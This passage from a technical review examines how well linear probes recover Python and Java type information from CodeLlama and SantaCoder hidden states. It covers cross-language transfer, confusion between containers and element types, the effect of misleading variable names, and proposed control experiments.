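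An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, had much more trouble with these copies. It identified the digit in 12% to 27% of cases at first and in at most 52% after training on about 45,000 questions. Those questions varied widely in wording, but when the prompts differed only in their numbers, an ordinary probe identified the numbers at least 96% of the time. TypeProbe's programs are probably closer to this easier case, since one generator produces them and the declared result type is always in the same place before the gap.

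*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) also found traces of nearby tokens in Llama 2 7B, which belongs to the model family Meta used to build CodeLlama. Its linear probes had trouble recovering preceding tokens from the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", but had no comparable trouble with other tokens.

Probes trained on annotated code do badly on untyped code, as they should if they mostly detect a copied word, since untyped code has no word to copy. The score for CodeLlama falls from 83 on annotated code to 20 on untyped code, and the score for SantaCoder falls from 79 to 17. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the signal in untyped code is weaker, and even probes trained on untyped code reach only 44 and 40. But the probes trained on annotated code get less than half of those scores, whereas for the argument type they get 98% and 86% of what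 probes trained on untyped code get.

The choice of layer can't explain the drop in SantaCoder, since all three result-type probes read layer 12. It may explain part of the drop in CodeLlama. The Java-trained probe there scores 4 on untyped code, but it reads layer 14, and the best layer for untyped code is 18.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found a similar asymmetry with emotions. One set of texts contained words such as "devastated" or "furious", and the other conveyed emotions only through situations, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. In all six models, probes trained on the texts without emotion words transferred better than those trained on the texts with them. The first group scored 0.92 to 0.96 and the second 0.81 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeman suggests that the probes trained on emotion words had partly learned to rely on those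 words.

The comparison with Keeman's study is limited because its two sets of texts came from different sources, while TypeProbe uses matched programs. The gap also shrank in larger models in Keeman's study, but in TypeProbe it is wider in the larger model, CodeLlama. Transfer from untyped to annotated code scores 54 points higher than the reverse for CodeLlama and 37 points higher for SantaCoder.

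### Better scores on annotated code

The probes trained on untyped code predict the result type better on annotated code than on new untyped programs. CodeLlama's score rises from 44 to 74 (about 56.5% to 86.5% accuracy), and SantaCoder's from 40 to 54 (about 52.5% to 66.5%). On annotated code, both exceed the 56% accuracy that a probe could reach by picking one of the two functions' return types at random.

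Literals can't explain the improvement, because the untyped programs have them too. The probe's weights and layer stay the same and only the annotations change, so the annotations must move the hidden states further along the directions that already separate types in untyped code. Gorgone and Carcassi don't discuss this improvement, but it supports their interpretation better than any of the argument-type scores do.

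Copying is probably still involved. The model may carry the word `int` to the final marker. That would explain why the information is there, but not why a probe trained on unannotated code can use it, unless the copied word and the evidence in untyped code affect the hidden state in similar ways.

It may seem strange that a probe can do better on a kind of code it wasn't trained on. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula that shows how this can happen. They consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then has to do it on blue ones. For types, the equivalent would be a probe that learns to tell ints from strings on untyped code and then has to do it on annotated code. Its error rate is approximately

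error ≈ Φ(−α × d / 2σ).

Here d is the distance between the average hidden states for ints and strings in the test code, and σ is the spread of the hidden states along the probe's direction. The cosine α measures how well the int-to-string direction in the training code matches the one in the test code. It is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.

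Suppose the types are much easier to separate in annotated code, with d/2σ equal to 2, than in untyped code, where it is 0.5. Suppose also that α between the two kinds of code is 0.5 and that the spread is the same in every direction. The formula then gives these accuracies, with guessing at 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on | α | d/2σ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untyped | Untyped | 1 | 0.5 | 69% |
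| Untyped | Annotated | 0.5 | 2 | 84% |
| Annotated | Annotated | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Annotated | Untyped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |

The probe trained on untyped code loses some accuracy on annotated code because the directions match only partly, but it gains more because the types are further apart there. The probe trained on annotated code loses accuracy on untyped code both because the directions match only partly and because the types are closer together. The numbers are invented, but they produce the same pattern as the result-type scores. The same partial overlap can therefore produce good transfer one way and poor transfer the other, so a large asymmetry doesn't mean that the two probes have found unrelated signals.

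The formula leaves out one source of error because it assumes that the probe's threshold lies halfway between the two averages in the test code. Gorgone and Carcassi keep the threshold from the training code, so if all Java hidden states differ from the Python ones by a constant amount, the probe will predict some types too often even if its directions are right. Such a shift could explain why CodeLlama's result-type probe predicts `int` too often when it moves from untyped Python to Java.

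Such shifts seem common. In four of Keeman's six models, the hidden states clustered more by the kind of text than by the emotion. CodeLlama's score of 45 on Java may therefore understate how much the two languages share. One could check this by keeping the weights W and refitting only the eight numbers in b on some Java programs.

### Function choice

The probes for function choice also score higher on annotated code. CodeLlama's goes from 12 on untyped code to 29 on both annotated Python and Java, and SantaCoder's goes from 4 to 25 on annotated Python and 16 on Java. SantaCoder's probe is 54% accurate on untyped code, the kind it was trained on, and about 75% accurate on annotated Python. Gorgone and Carcassi cite this transfer as further evidence of a shared signal.

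A copied type name is a less likely explanation here, because no annotation specifies which function is right. A linear probe can't compare types by itself, so the model has to compare them first.

A probe that reaches 75% on annotated code must have learned something relevant, even if it scores close to chance on the untyped code it was trained on. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) covers grammar probes in 17 languages. Four of the probes did no better than guessing in their own language, and Rahbar argues that their transfer scores can't be interpreted. This is a good reason not to read much into a low score from a bad probe, but it doesn't apply to a score as high as 75%.

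The probe may have learned something that has little to do with types. If the candidates are always called `f_a` and `f_b`, it could have found the direction that encodes whether the model is about to output `a` or `b`. That direction would be the same in untyped and annotated code, and the probe would do better on annotated code only because the model more often picks the right candidate there. Ruling this out would require varying the letters so that they no longer predict which candidate is right.

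Since function choice has only two possible answers, one can invert Yang and colleagues' formula to estimate how much the directions overlap. Comparing transfer scores with those of probes trained on the test code itself gives an α between about 0.4 and 0.6 for untyped and annotated Python. This is a rough estimate that Gorgone and Carcassi don't make, and it ignores that the probes read somewhat different layers. But two random directions in SantaCoder's 2,048-dimensional hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

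### What the shared signal could be

The result-type scores suggest that the models encode types in partly the same way whether or not the code states them. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from similar evidence. In all five models it tested, fewer probes succeeded when they were trained on another language, but enough did to suggest that some models use a shared encoding across languages. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) also use experiments that change the model's activations to argue that it predicts types in Python and TypeScript with a shared mechanism.

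Transfer is necessary but not sufficient to show that type is one of the main things the hidden states represent. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this in a simulation with two known variables. Probes on a network with random weights transferred worse than probes on a trained network at small and moderate sizes, but almost as well at large sizes. A signal can therefore be easy to read in two settings even if it makes up a small part of the hidden state.

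The improvement on annotated code also has a simpler possible explanation. Untyped Python code can still contain type names, because these names also work as functions. For example, `str(5)` turns the number 5 into text. The published example doesn't contain such a call, but a generator that needs a function from int to str could easily use `return str(x)`. If many of the untyped programs do this, the probe may have learned to detect the word `str`, and annotations would put that word closer to the gap. The improvement would still show that the model treats the word similarly in both places, but this is a much weaker finding than a shared encoding of types. Retraining the probe on programs without any type names would show whether this explanation is correct.

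It would also help to know which annotations cause the improvement. The annotation before the call gives the answer directly, while those in the function definitions could help the model work it out. Putting a false annotation before the call would test which one the prediction depends on. Python would still run `y: str = f_?(n)` if the right function returned an int. If the probe then predicted str, its prediction would be following the annotation before the call. If it predicted int, the information would have to come from the functions.

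Until someone runs such a test, the improvement on annotated code isn't evidence that the models infer result types, because they can copy the types from the annotations. Only the scores on untyped code, 44 and 40, bear on inference, and they don't settle the question.

The transfer also does not show that a model can learn about types without annotations. The overlap could even result from the written types in the models' training data, because a model can better predict what follows `int n =` in Java if it links the word `int` to whole numbers.

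All three sets implement the same programs in different notations, so it is also unknown how far the overlap extends beyond these programs. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which trained probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write, gives some reason for caution about artificial training data. When moved to other datasets, probes trained on natural-language data beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on synthetic data did so in only 2 of 28. The obvious next step is to test TypeProbe's probes on code from real repositories, where existing annotations could supply many of the labels.

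## Confusions between containers and element types

An accuracy score counts every error equally. Mistaking a list of ints for a list of floats lowers the score as much as mistaking it for a string, even though the first error gets the container right. Gorgone and Carcassi also published confusion matrices, which show which types the probes mix up. On untyped Python, they suggest that the probes often recover whether a value is a list more reliably than the type of its elements.

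### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix for eight types has one row for each true type and one column for each predicted type. In a row-normalized matrix, each row adds up to 100%, and each cell gives the share of programs with that true type for which the probe made that prediction. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so if the eight types are equally common, the average of the diagonal cells is the probe's accuracy.

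Here is an invented row for programs in which the true type is list of int:

| int | float | bool | str | list of int | list of float | list of bool | list of str |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 56% | 24% | 10% | 5% |

The probe predicts the correct type in 56% of these programs and some kind of list in 95% of them, so most of its errors are about the element type. In a confusion matrix that places the four base types before the four list types, these errors fall in the quarter where both the true and predicted types are lists. Errors that confuse a list with a base type fall in the two off-diagonal quarters.

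If all types are equally common and the probe predicts each one as often as it occurs, every column also adds up to 100%. A column total of 200% would mean that the probe predicts that type twice as often as it occurs.

### Errors on untyped and typed code

Gorgone and Carcassi show confusion matrices for probes trained on untyped Python. These cover the argument type and the result type, each on normal programs and on programs with misleading names, as well as the result type on Java. They see the list pattern in both models, but their text gives no percentages for it. The pattern is weaker for probes trained and tested on annotated Python or on Java, where the matrices are nearly diagonal when the names aren't misleading. In annotated Python and Java, the written type gives the element type as clearly as the container.

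On normal untyped code, the probes predict the argument type with about 97% accuracy, so even if all their errors concern the element type, they get it right almost every time. The pattern matters more for the result type, where the probes are wrong in nearly half of the programs, and for code with misleading names, where accuracy on the argument type drops to about 73.5% in CodeLlama and 88.5% in SantaCoder.

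### Separating the container from the element

Each of the eight types answers two questions. Is the value a list, and which of the four base types is it or does it contain? A prediction is correct only if both answers are, so

accuracy = share with the right container × share with the right element among those.

CodeLlama's result-type probe has an accuracy of about 56.5% on untyped code. That figure fits many combinations:

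| Right container | Right element, given the right container | Container, rescaled | Element, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 71% | 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 59% | 90% | 46% |

The last two columns rescale the probe's accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. This is necessary because guessing gives 50% for the container, which has two possible answers, but only 25% for the element, which has four. After rescaling, the probe's raw accuracies of 80% for the container and 71% for the element are practically equal. With the element at 71%, the container is ahead only if the probe gets it right in more than about 80% of programs.

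The container share would also help explain how the probe reaches 56.5%. A probe that picked one of the two functions' return types at random would get the container right 75% of the time, because the wrong function's type has a 50% chance of having the right container. A probe that identified the full type in half of the programs and chose at random in the rest would also get 75%. Both figures assume that the two return types are independent and that all types are equally common. A container share well above 75% would mean that neither strategy explains the score, and that the probe can sometimes decode from the hidden states that the result is a list, but not what the list contains. Gorgone and Carcassi have released their code and datasets, so other researchers could compute this share.

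### Ints, floats and misleading names

Among the base types, the probes have particular trouble telling int from float, which support many of the same operations. *TypyBench* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two types by dividing the number of operations they share by the number that at least one of them supports. Int and float score 0.6, while int and str score only 0.06. Int and float literals also look similar, often differing only by a decimal point.

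When names are misleading, SantaCoder's argument-type probe more often mistakes ints for floats, while CodeLlama's more often mistakes floats for ints. Both models receive the same programs, so a bias in the programs alone can't explain the difference. Strings remain comparatively easy to identify in both models. Similar confusions appear in annotated Python and Java when names are misleading, even though the text still contains the correct types.

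The probes also confuse list types with each other more often when names are misleading, possibly in part because of how Gorgone and Carcassi chose the names. Each name suggests one of the seven wrong types, picked at random. For a list of ints, six of these have the wrong element type but only four have the wrong container, because the other three are also lists. A probe influenced by names would therefore get the element type wrong more often than the container, even if the model encoded both equally well. Choosing names that contradict only the container in some programs and only the element type in others would remove this imbalance.

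When CodeLlama's result-type probe moves from untyped Python to Java, it predicts int too often. The dataset contains each type equally often, so int should make up only 12.5% of the predictions. Whether the probe still gets the container right depends on which types it mistakes for int. If they are mostly floats, the container is still right. If they are lists of ints, only the element type is right, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. SantaCoder's probe distinguishes most types on Java, with slightly more confusion among number types and among list types.

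### Evidence in the program text

The container may be easier to recover simply because the code contains more evidence for it. Suppose one of the functions looks like this:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return [x]
```

A function can determine the container type of its result without determining the element type. A function that takes `x` and returns `[x]` always returns a list, but the element type is the type of `x`, so a model has to combine the function with the call to determine it. The built-in function `sorted` similarly returns a list of ints or a list of strings, depending on its input.

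*Typify* (2026) describes a program that infers Python types from how code uses each value. The program records an empty list as a list with an unknown element type, and infers that type only when later lines add items.

The first suggestion from *Typify* was exactly right for 55.9% of about 94,000 types from real Python projects, and had at least the right outer type for 66.4%. Only 22.4% of the types were generic, meaning types such as `list[int]` that have other types inside them. If the whole 10.5-point gap comes from generic types, Typify got the outer type right and the contents wrong in nearly half of them. Typify uses fixed rules and a search through annotated code instead of a neural network, so this pattern can arise without hidden states.

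Language models also have more trouble with nested types when they write types out. Dong and colleagues removed the annotations from 50 Python repositories and asked nine language models, most of them from 2024, to restore the types. They sorted the results by depth, which is 1 for a simple type such as int and 2 for a list of ints. The scores below are averages over the nine models:

| Depth | Exactly right | Similarity score |
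|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.725 |
| 2 | 54.0% | 0.654 |
| 3 | 39.4% | 0.621 |
| 4 | 30.7% | 0.597 |
| 5 | 21.1% | 0.598 |

For a type such as list of int, the outer type and the contents each count for half of the similarity score. If the correct type is "list of int", a prediction of "list of str" scores (1 + 0.06)/2, or 0.53, and "list of float" scores 0.8. As nesting deepens, the similarity score falls much more slowly than the share of exact matches, so many of the wrong predictions for deeply nested types are partly right.

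Some of the drop in exact matches is unavoidable because a nested type has more parts to get right. GPT-4o got 79.2% of types exactly right at depth 1 and 65.3% at depth 2, but it made no prediction in about 10% of cases. If those cases are spread evenly over the depths, it was right on 88% of the simple types and 72% of the depth-2 types that it did predict. If it had an independent 88% chance of getting each of two parts right, it would get both right 77% of the time. By this rough estimate, the need to get two parts right accounts for about two thirds of the drop. The rest suggests that the contents of a container are somewhat harder to infer than a simple type on its own.

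*TypePro* (2026) more directly supports the view that the location of evidence about a type matters. Its tool collects relevant code from across a project and gives it to a language model. With GPT-4.1, the tool predicted 93.2% of elementary types, such as int and str, and 82.6% of generic types exactly. In a separate comparison, leaving out the tool's analysis across functions lowered accuracy by 11.1 points for elementary types and 14.7 points for generic ones, so evidence from other functions helped somewhat more with generic types.

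The difference between elementary and generic types doesn't appear in every model. With openPangu-Embedded-7B, a much smaller model, *TypePro* was right on 65.5% of generic types but 50.8% of elementary ones. These results also come from real code with meaningful names, and they measure the models' output, not what a linear probe can decode from their activations. They make the textual-evidence explanation plausible for the probes, but they don't establish it.

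### Types encoded in levels

The model could also encode types in levels, with a strong signal for whether a value is a list and weaker ones for what it contains. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found this arrangement for ordinary words. They looked for the directions along which the vectors for words about organisms vary most. One of the strongest separated animals from plants, and weaker ones separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same pattern appeared in word2vec, a much simpler method for turning words into vectors, and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to choose its output.

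Nava and Wyart explain this by word co-occurrence, since words that are close in the hierarchy tend to appear near each other more often. They prove that, under simplified conditions, this is enough to make the broad divisions stronger than the fine ones.

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work for types. Let the similarity of a type to itself be 1, the similarity of two lists or two base types 0.5, and the similarity of a list and a base type 0.2. Each type then has three others in its own group and four in the other group. The strength of the direction that separates lists from base types (its eigenvalue, in mathematical terms) is

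1 + 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.7.

Each direction that separates types within a group has a strength of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The first direction is stronger whenever types in the same group are more similar to each other than to types in the other group. This seems likely for code, where all kinds of lists appear with brackets, `len` and `append`. Levels in the hidden states could therefore come from the evidence in the training data, and both explanations may be right.

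This work may not apply to probes on code, for two reasons. Nava and Wyart studied the model's vectors for individual words, not hidden states that summarize a program. Their words are also single tokens, while a type such as `list[int]` usually takes several. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies such hierarchies in names of several tokens and in the intermediate layers, which is closer to probing for types.

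### Proposed tests

Gorgone and Carcassi don't report tests that separate these explanations, but their setup would allow several. The simplest is to change the evidence in the text. `"ash oak".split()` produces a list of strings without square brackets, so programs with such expressions would show how much the probes depend on brackets. Other programs could add evidence for the element type, for example by doing arithmetic on an item of the list. If the element type then became as easy to recover as the container, the original gap would have come from weaker evidence for the element type in the text.

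Another proposal is to train a probe to distinguish int, float, bool and str only on programs where the value is a base type, and then test whether it can identify the element types of lists. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalization, as in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. A much higher score would suggest that the model represents an int in a similar way whether it stands alone or in a list. The test should use the result type, because a probe for the argument type could succeed just by detecting digits, which appear in both `5` and `[5, 7]`.

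A low score would be harder to interpret. Models may store more features than a hidden state has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear probe can then be perfect on its training data and still fail on new combinations of the same features. A list of ints would be such a combination for a probe trained only on standalone ints. The paper estimates that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods but about 20,000 with a linear probe. CodeLlama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The model could therefore represent ints the same way inside and outside lists even if a linear probe failed to transfer.

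One can also reverse the probe and predict the hidden state from the type. Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe in their simulation with two known variables. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly on wide networks, whether random or trained. In the reverse direction, the variables explained only about 20% of the variation in the random network's features, compared with 99% in a network trained with strong weight decay. For types, one could compare how much of the variation in the hidden states the container and the element type each explain. If the container explained more even in programs with equally clear evidence for both, that would favor the idea that the model encodes types in levels.

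## What misleading names do to the probes

In the programs described so far, names give no information about types because Gorgone and Carcassi chose them at random. They also tested the probes on programs in which every name suggests a wrong type.

### The renamed programs

In this version, a variable's name is `var_` followed by one of the seven types it doesn't have. A function's name is `f_` followed by a type it doesn't return. Gorgone and Carcassi don't print a renamed program, but their rule could turn the earlier Python example

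```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

into this:

```python
def f_str(var_bool):
    return var_bool + 1

def f_float(var_int):
    return len(var_int)

var_str = 30328
var_float = f_?(var_str)
```

Both versions do the same thing, and the first function is still the right one to fill the gap. But the model now has to complete that function's name with `str`, even though it returns an int.

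The rule needs a way to keep the two function names different. If the generator drew them independently, they would be identical in about one program in eight, and in Python the second definition would replace the first. Gorgone and Carcassi don't explain how they avoid this.

The probes and the layers they read stayed the same for the renamed programs. The original names were random, so the renaming removed no helpful names. Any fall in the scores must therefore come from something the new names add.

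### Scores with misleading names

Each cell gives the selectivity with random names, then with misleading names. Adding 12.5 gives the approximate accuracy.

| Task | Trained on | CodeLlama: untyped Python | CodeLlama: annotated Python | CodeLlama: Java | SantaCoder: untyped Python | SantaCoder: annotated Python | SantaCoder: Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | Untyped Python | 84 → 61 | 83 → 48 | 47 → 28 | 85 → 76 | 86 → 77 | 73 → 53 |
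| Argument type | Annotated Python | 82 → 58 | 86 → 64 | 61 → 41 | 73 → 48 | 86 → 70 | 48 → 27 |
| Argument type | Java | 73 → 39 | 77 → 36 | 87 → 74 | 64 → 53 | 68 → 51 | 87 → 71 |
| Result type | Untyped Python | 44 → 32 | 74 → 55 | 45 → 25 | 40 → 32 | 54 → 39 | 53 → 27 |
| Result type | Annotated Python | 20 → −3 | 83 → 69 | 84 → 77 | 17 → −2 | 79 → 68 | 77 → 53 |
| Result type | Java | 4 → −4 | 45 → 25 | 91 → 80 | 15 → 2 | 70 → 54 | 83 → 72 |

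For probes trained and tested on untyped Python, misleading names lower accuracy on the argument type from about 96.5% to 73.5% in CodeLlama and from 97.5% to 88.5% in SantaCoder. Accuracy on the result type falls to about 44.5% in both models, which is well above guessing but below the 56% that a probe could reach by picking one of the two functions' return types at random.

Misleading names can lower a probe's score much more when it is used on a different kind of code than it was trained on. The score of CodeLlama's Java-trained probe for the argument type drops from 77 to 36 on annotated Python (from about 89.5% accuracy to 48.5%), but only from 87 to 74 on Java.

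Scores also fall when the code states the correct types. In annotated Python, the last line of the example would be `var_float: int = f_?(var_str)`, with the correct result type, `int`, between the misleading name and the gap. The result-type probes trained on annotated Python still fall from 83 to 69 and from 79 to 68 on such code. Annotations don't reliably reduce the drop for argument types either. In SantaCoder, the argument-type probe trained and tested on untyped Python loses less than its counterparts for annotated Python and Java.

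The function-choice scores help with the earlier worry that a probe may only detect whether the model is about to produce `a` or `b`. These probes must be detecting something else, because they still work on renamed programs, where the names end in randomly chosen types and the next letter can't help. SantaCoder's function-choice probe, trained on untyped code, scores 28 on renamed annotated Python, slightly more than the 25 it scored with random names. CodeLlama's falls from 29 to 20, which is still about 70% accuracy.

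### Mixed cues or unfamiliar programs

One explanation for the falling scores is that names and real evidence affect the hidden state in similar ways. The word `str` in `var_str` may push the hidden state in the direction that normally marks strings, while the digits in `30328` push it toward int. A linear probe adds up both effects. If the digits add 3 to the int score and the name adds 2 to the str score, the probe still predicts int, but if the trace of the digits is weaker and adds only 1.5, it predicts str.

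Names were random in the probe's training programs, so it can't have learned to rely on them. If names do mislead the probe, the cause must be how the model represents them. The model might treat the value as more string-like, or the word `str` might just produce a pattern in its representation that resembles a type.

The probe may instead fail because the renamed programs are unlike anything in its training data. Their names share the same prefixes, contain type words and may take more tokens. These changes could shift the hidden states enough to cause errors even if the model still represents the types just as clearly.

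Probes often do worse on data that differs from their training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With other training data, it scored between 0.26 and 0.46. Linear probes trained on each kind of data separately could still do well, so the information was still present, but its relationship to the hidden states had changed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes for whether a statement is true also became less accurate after superficial changes to the input.

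The negative scores in the table favor the idea that the names themselves mislead the probes. If a probe's predictions have nothing to do with the true type, it should still be right 12.5% of the time. Unfamiliar programs could push a probe down to that level but have no obvious reason to push it lower. Misleading names could, because a probe that follows the name of the function or of the result variable is always wrong. If it follows such a name in a share s of the programs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

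(1 − s) × 12.5%.

A selectivity of −4 means an accuracy of about 8.5%, which would make s about 32%.

This evidence has limits. The negative scores all come from probes trained on code with written types and tested on untyped code. Those probes probably rely on a type word copied from just before the gap, and in renamed untyped code the only type word there may be the one in the name. The same table contains CodeLlama's impossible score of 91, so a few points below zero may not mean much. The probes trained on untyped code stay well above chance, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

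The drop also grows toward the last layers, even for the probes trained on Java or annotated Python, which stay accurate in those layers when names are random. Near the output, the hidden state has to specify the next token, which in a renamed program begins the name of a wrong type. The drop may grow because the probes are picking up that token. Renaming only the variables and leaving the functions with neutral names would show how much this contributes.

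### Controls for the two explanations

The most useful control would be to give the programs names that are unfamiliar in form but neutral in meaning. The name `var_lamp` has the same prefix as `var_str` but suggests no type. A version with correct names would help too, because there the two explanations predict opposite changes:

| New names | Example for an int | If names act as type evidence | If unfamiliar names cause the errors |
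|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | `var_lamp` | little change | scores fall |
| Correct | `var_int` | scores stay the same or rise | scores fall |
| Misleading | `var_str` | scores fall | scores fall |

The form of the names and their meaning could both contribute to the drop. For example, if CodeLlama's argument-type probe scored 75 with neutral names, 9 of the 23 points it loses would come from form and 14 from meaning.

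Gorgone and Carcassi could also check, without any new programs, how often a wrong prediction matches the type the misleading name suggests. Each name suggests one of seven wrong types, chosen at random, so if its meaning had no effect, about one in seven errors should match it. The published confusion matrices can't show this because they combine results from programs that use different names.

Retraining the probes on renamed programs would show whether the type information is still there, but not what caused the original drop, since a retrained probe could learn to discount misleading names as well as get used to unfamiliar ones. Before retraining, the programs would also need to be changed so that names are drawn from all eight types. At present, a name never suggests the correct type, so a probe could learn to rule out the type it suggests.

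### Neutral and misleading names in tests of model answers

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares neutral and misleading names, but it tests models' answers instead of probes. In one test, a model chose between the correct description of a piece of code and a description of the unrelated program that supplied the misleading names.

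| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the four models, losing the original names made almost no difference, but misleading names lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 points. The gap is hard to explain by the names being unfamiliar alone.

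The same study found very different results for types. Shen and colleagues took 317 variables from 217 Python projects, removed the annotations, and kept only cases where nearby code determined the type. They then renamed only that variable and asked three models for its type. With original names, accuracy ranged from 82.6% to 90.5%. Misleading names changed accuracy by −2.8 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with misleading names than with placeholders.

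TypeProbe's argument types are just as easy to determine from nearby code, yet CodeLlama's probe loses 23 points. One reason may be that Gorgone and Carcassi renamed everything, while Shen and colleagues changed one variable. Shen and colleagues also tested models other than CodeLlama and SantaCoder. The renaming may also lower the probe's accuracy more than it weakens the model's own ability to infer the type. Prompting CodeLlama for the types in the renamed programs, or renaming only the argument in TypeProbe, would help explain the difference.

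Training on renamed code may reduce the extra harm from misleading names. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT separately on code with random strings as names and on code with shuffled, misleading names. When the task was to find Python code matching a description, the score fell from the original 68.2% to 24.1% with random strings and 23.7% with misleading names. Nearly all the loss came from removing useful names. However, this task depends heavily on what names mean, so the loss is only weak evidence about type inference.

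### Type inference on new Java snippets

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *Unmasking the Genuine Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets*, tested whether models can infer types in code they have not seen before. The model has to supply the correct import lines missing from a Java snippet, rather than predict a type such as int or str. For example, a snippet may mention a type called `Logger`, which exists in several libraries, and the model has to identify the right library from clues such as which methods the code calls.

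Earlier studies tested this on StatType-SO, a set of 267 Stack Overflow snippets that has been on GitHub since 2017. Dong and colleagues found every snippet, with its answers, in the training data of the code model StarCoder2. They could not check the training data of the GPT and Llama models, but the answers have been public long enough that those models could have seen them too.

They therefore generated ThaliaType, a set of 300 new snippets, from the same six libraries. Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of required types that it finds. Llama 3.1 8B's precision was 59% lower on the new snippets than on the old ones, and its recall was 72% lower, the largest drops among the models without confirmed leakage. StarCoder2, which has confirmed leakage, had a 76% drop in recall.

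Dong and colleagues also made three edits that don't change what the code does. They replaced names with random three-word combinations, moved parts of expressions into new variables, and added an irrelevant Java keyword as a comment on every line. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, before and after all three edits. SnR is a conventional program that extracts constraints from each snippet, such as which methods a type must have, and looks up library types that satisfy them.

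| Tool | Old snippets | Old snippets, edited | New snippets | New snippets, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnR | 93.4% | 93.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 93.7% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1% | 83.7% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.9% | 73.8% | 36.4% | 31.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 81.7% | 67.9% | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 51.1% | 24.0% | 21.6% |

SnR's scores show that the new snippets contain enough evidence to infer most of the types. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the old snippets partly because they remembered the answers, and that the edits made those answers harder to recall.

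Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop in recall, because the new snippets also use much rarer types. About 37% of the types they require appear in fewer than 100 files in a large GitHub dataset, compared with 2% for the old snippets. If GPT-4o had kept its old recall at each level of rarity, the new mix of types would have lowered its overall recall from 95% to about 65%. Its actual recall was 44.5%, so rarity could account for roughly 60% of the drop. The same calculation gives about 43% for StarCoder2. Both estimates are rough because the old benchmark contains only 27 of the rarest types.

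The results of the edits don't fit the leakage explanation perfectly either. GPT-4o-mini lost more on the new snippets, which it could not have memorized, than on the old ones.

Renaming alone is the edit most relevant to TypeProbe. The variables in the new snippets already had random names, such as `pantsuits`, so renaming mostly replaced one set of arbitrary names with another. F1 scores changed by −4.3 to +3.1 points. This makes it somewhat less likely that unfamiliar names alone caused CodeLlama's 23-point drop, but a model's answers may be less sensitive to such changes than a fixed probe is.

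### What answers and probes can each reveal

Testing a model's answers directly measures whether it gets the type right, which is what a user cares about. It also doesn't require a separately trained classifier, which could fail on unfamiliar code. Researchers can also detect memorization by comparing results on public problems with results on new ones. A high probe score on StatType-SO would not have shown whether the model inferred the types or remembered the snippets. TypeProbe largely avoids this problem by generating its programs with random names and values.

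A wrong answer doesn't show where the model failed. When a model gives the wrong import for `Logger`, it may not have encoded the relevant method call, or it may have encoded the call but still output the more common library. Probes can help separate these cases by testing whether the hidden states contain the information, and at which layers. They also work on models such as SantaCoder that were not trained to answer questions.

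Researchers could use the renamed programs to record both the probe's prediction and the function that the model puts in the gap. If CodeLlama still filled the gap correctly in programs where the argument-type probe failed, the names would have affected the probe's prediction but not the model's completion. If the completions got worse in the same programs, that would suggest the names had affected how the model handles types, though the model might also just avoid completing `f_` with a type that doesn't fit.

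## Whether the probe or the model does the work

Because a probe trains on tens of thousands of labelled programs, it can learn things about types that the model never inferred. Suppose a hidden state records only that the text `len(` appeared. In the training programs, this text occurs with an int result, so the probe gives that record a positive weight for int. The probe will then predict int correctly on new programs, but the rule that `len` returns an int is in the probe's weights, not in the model.

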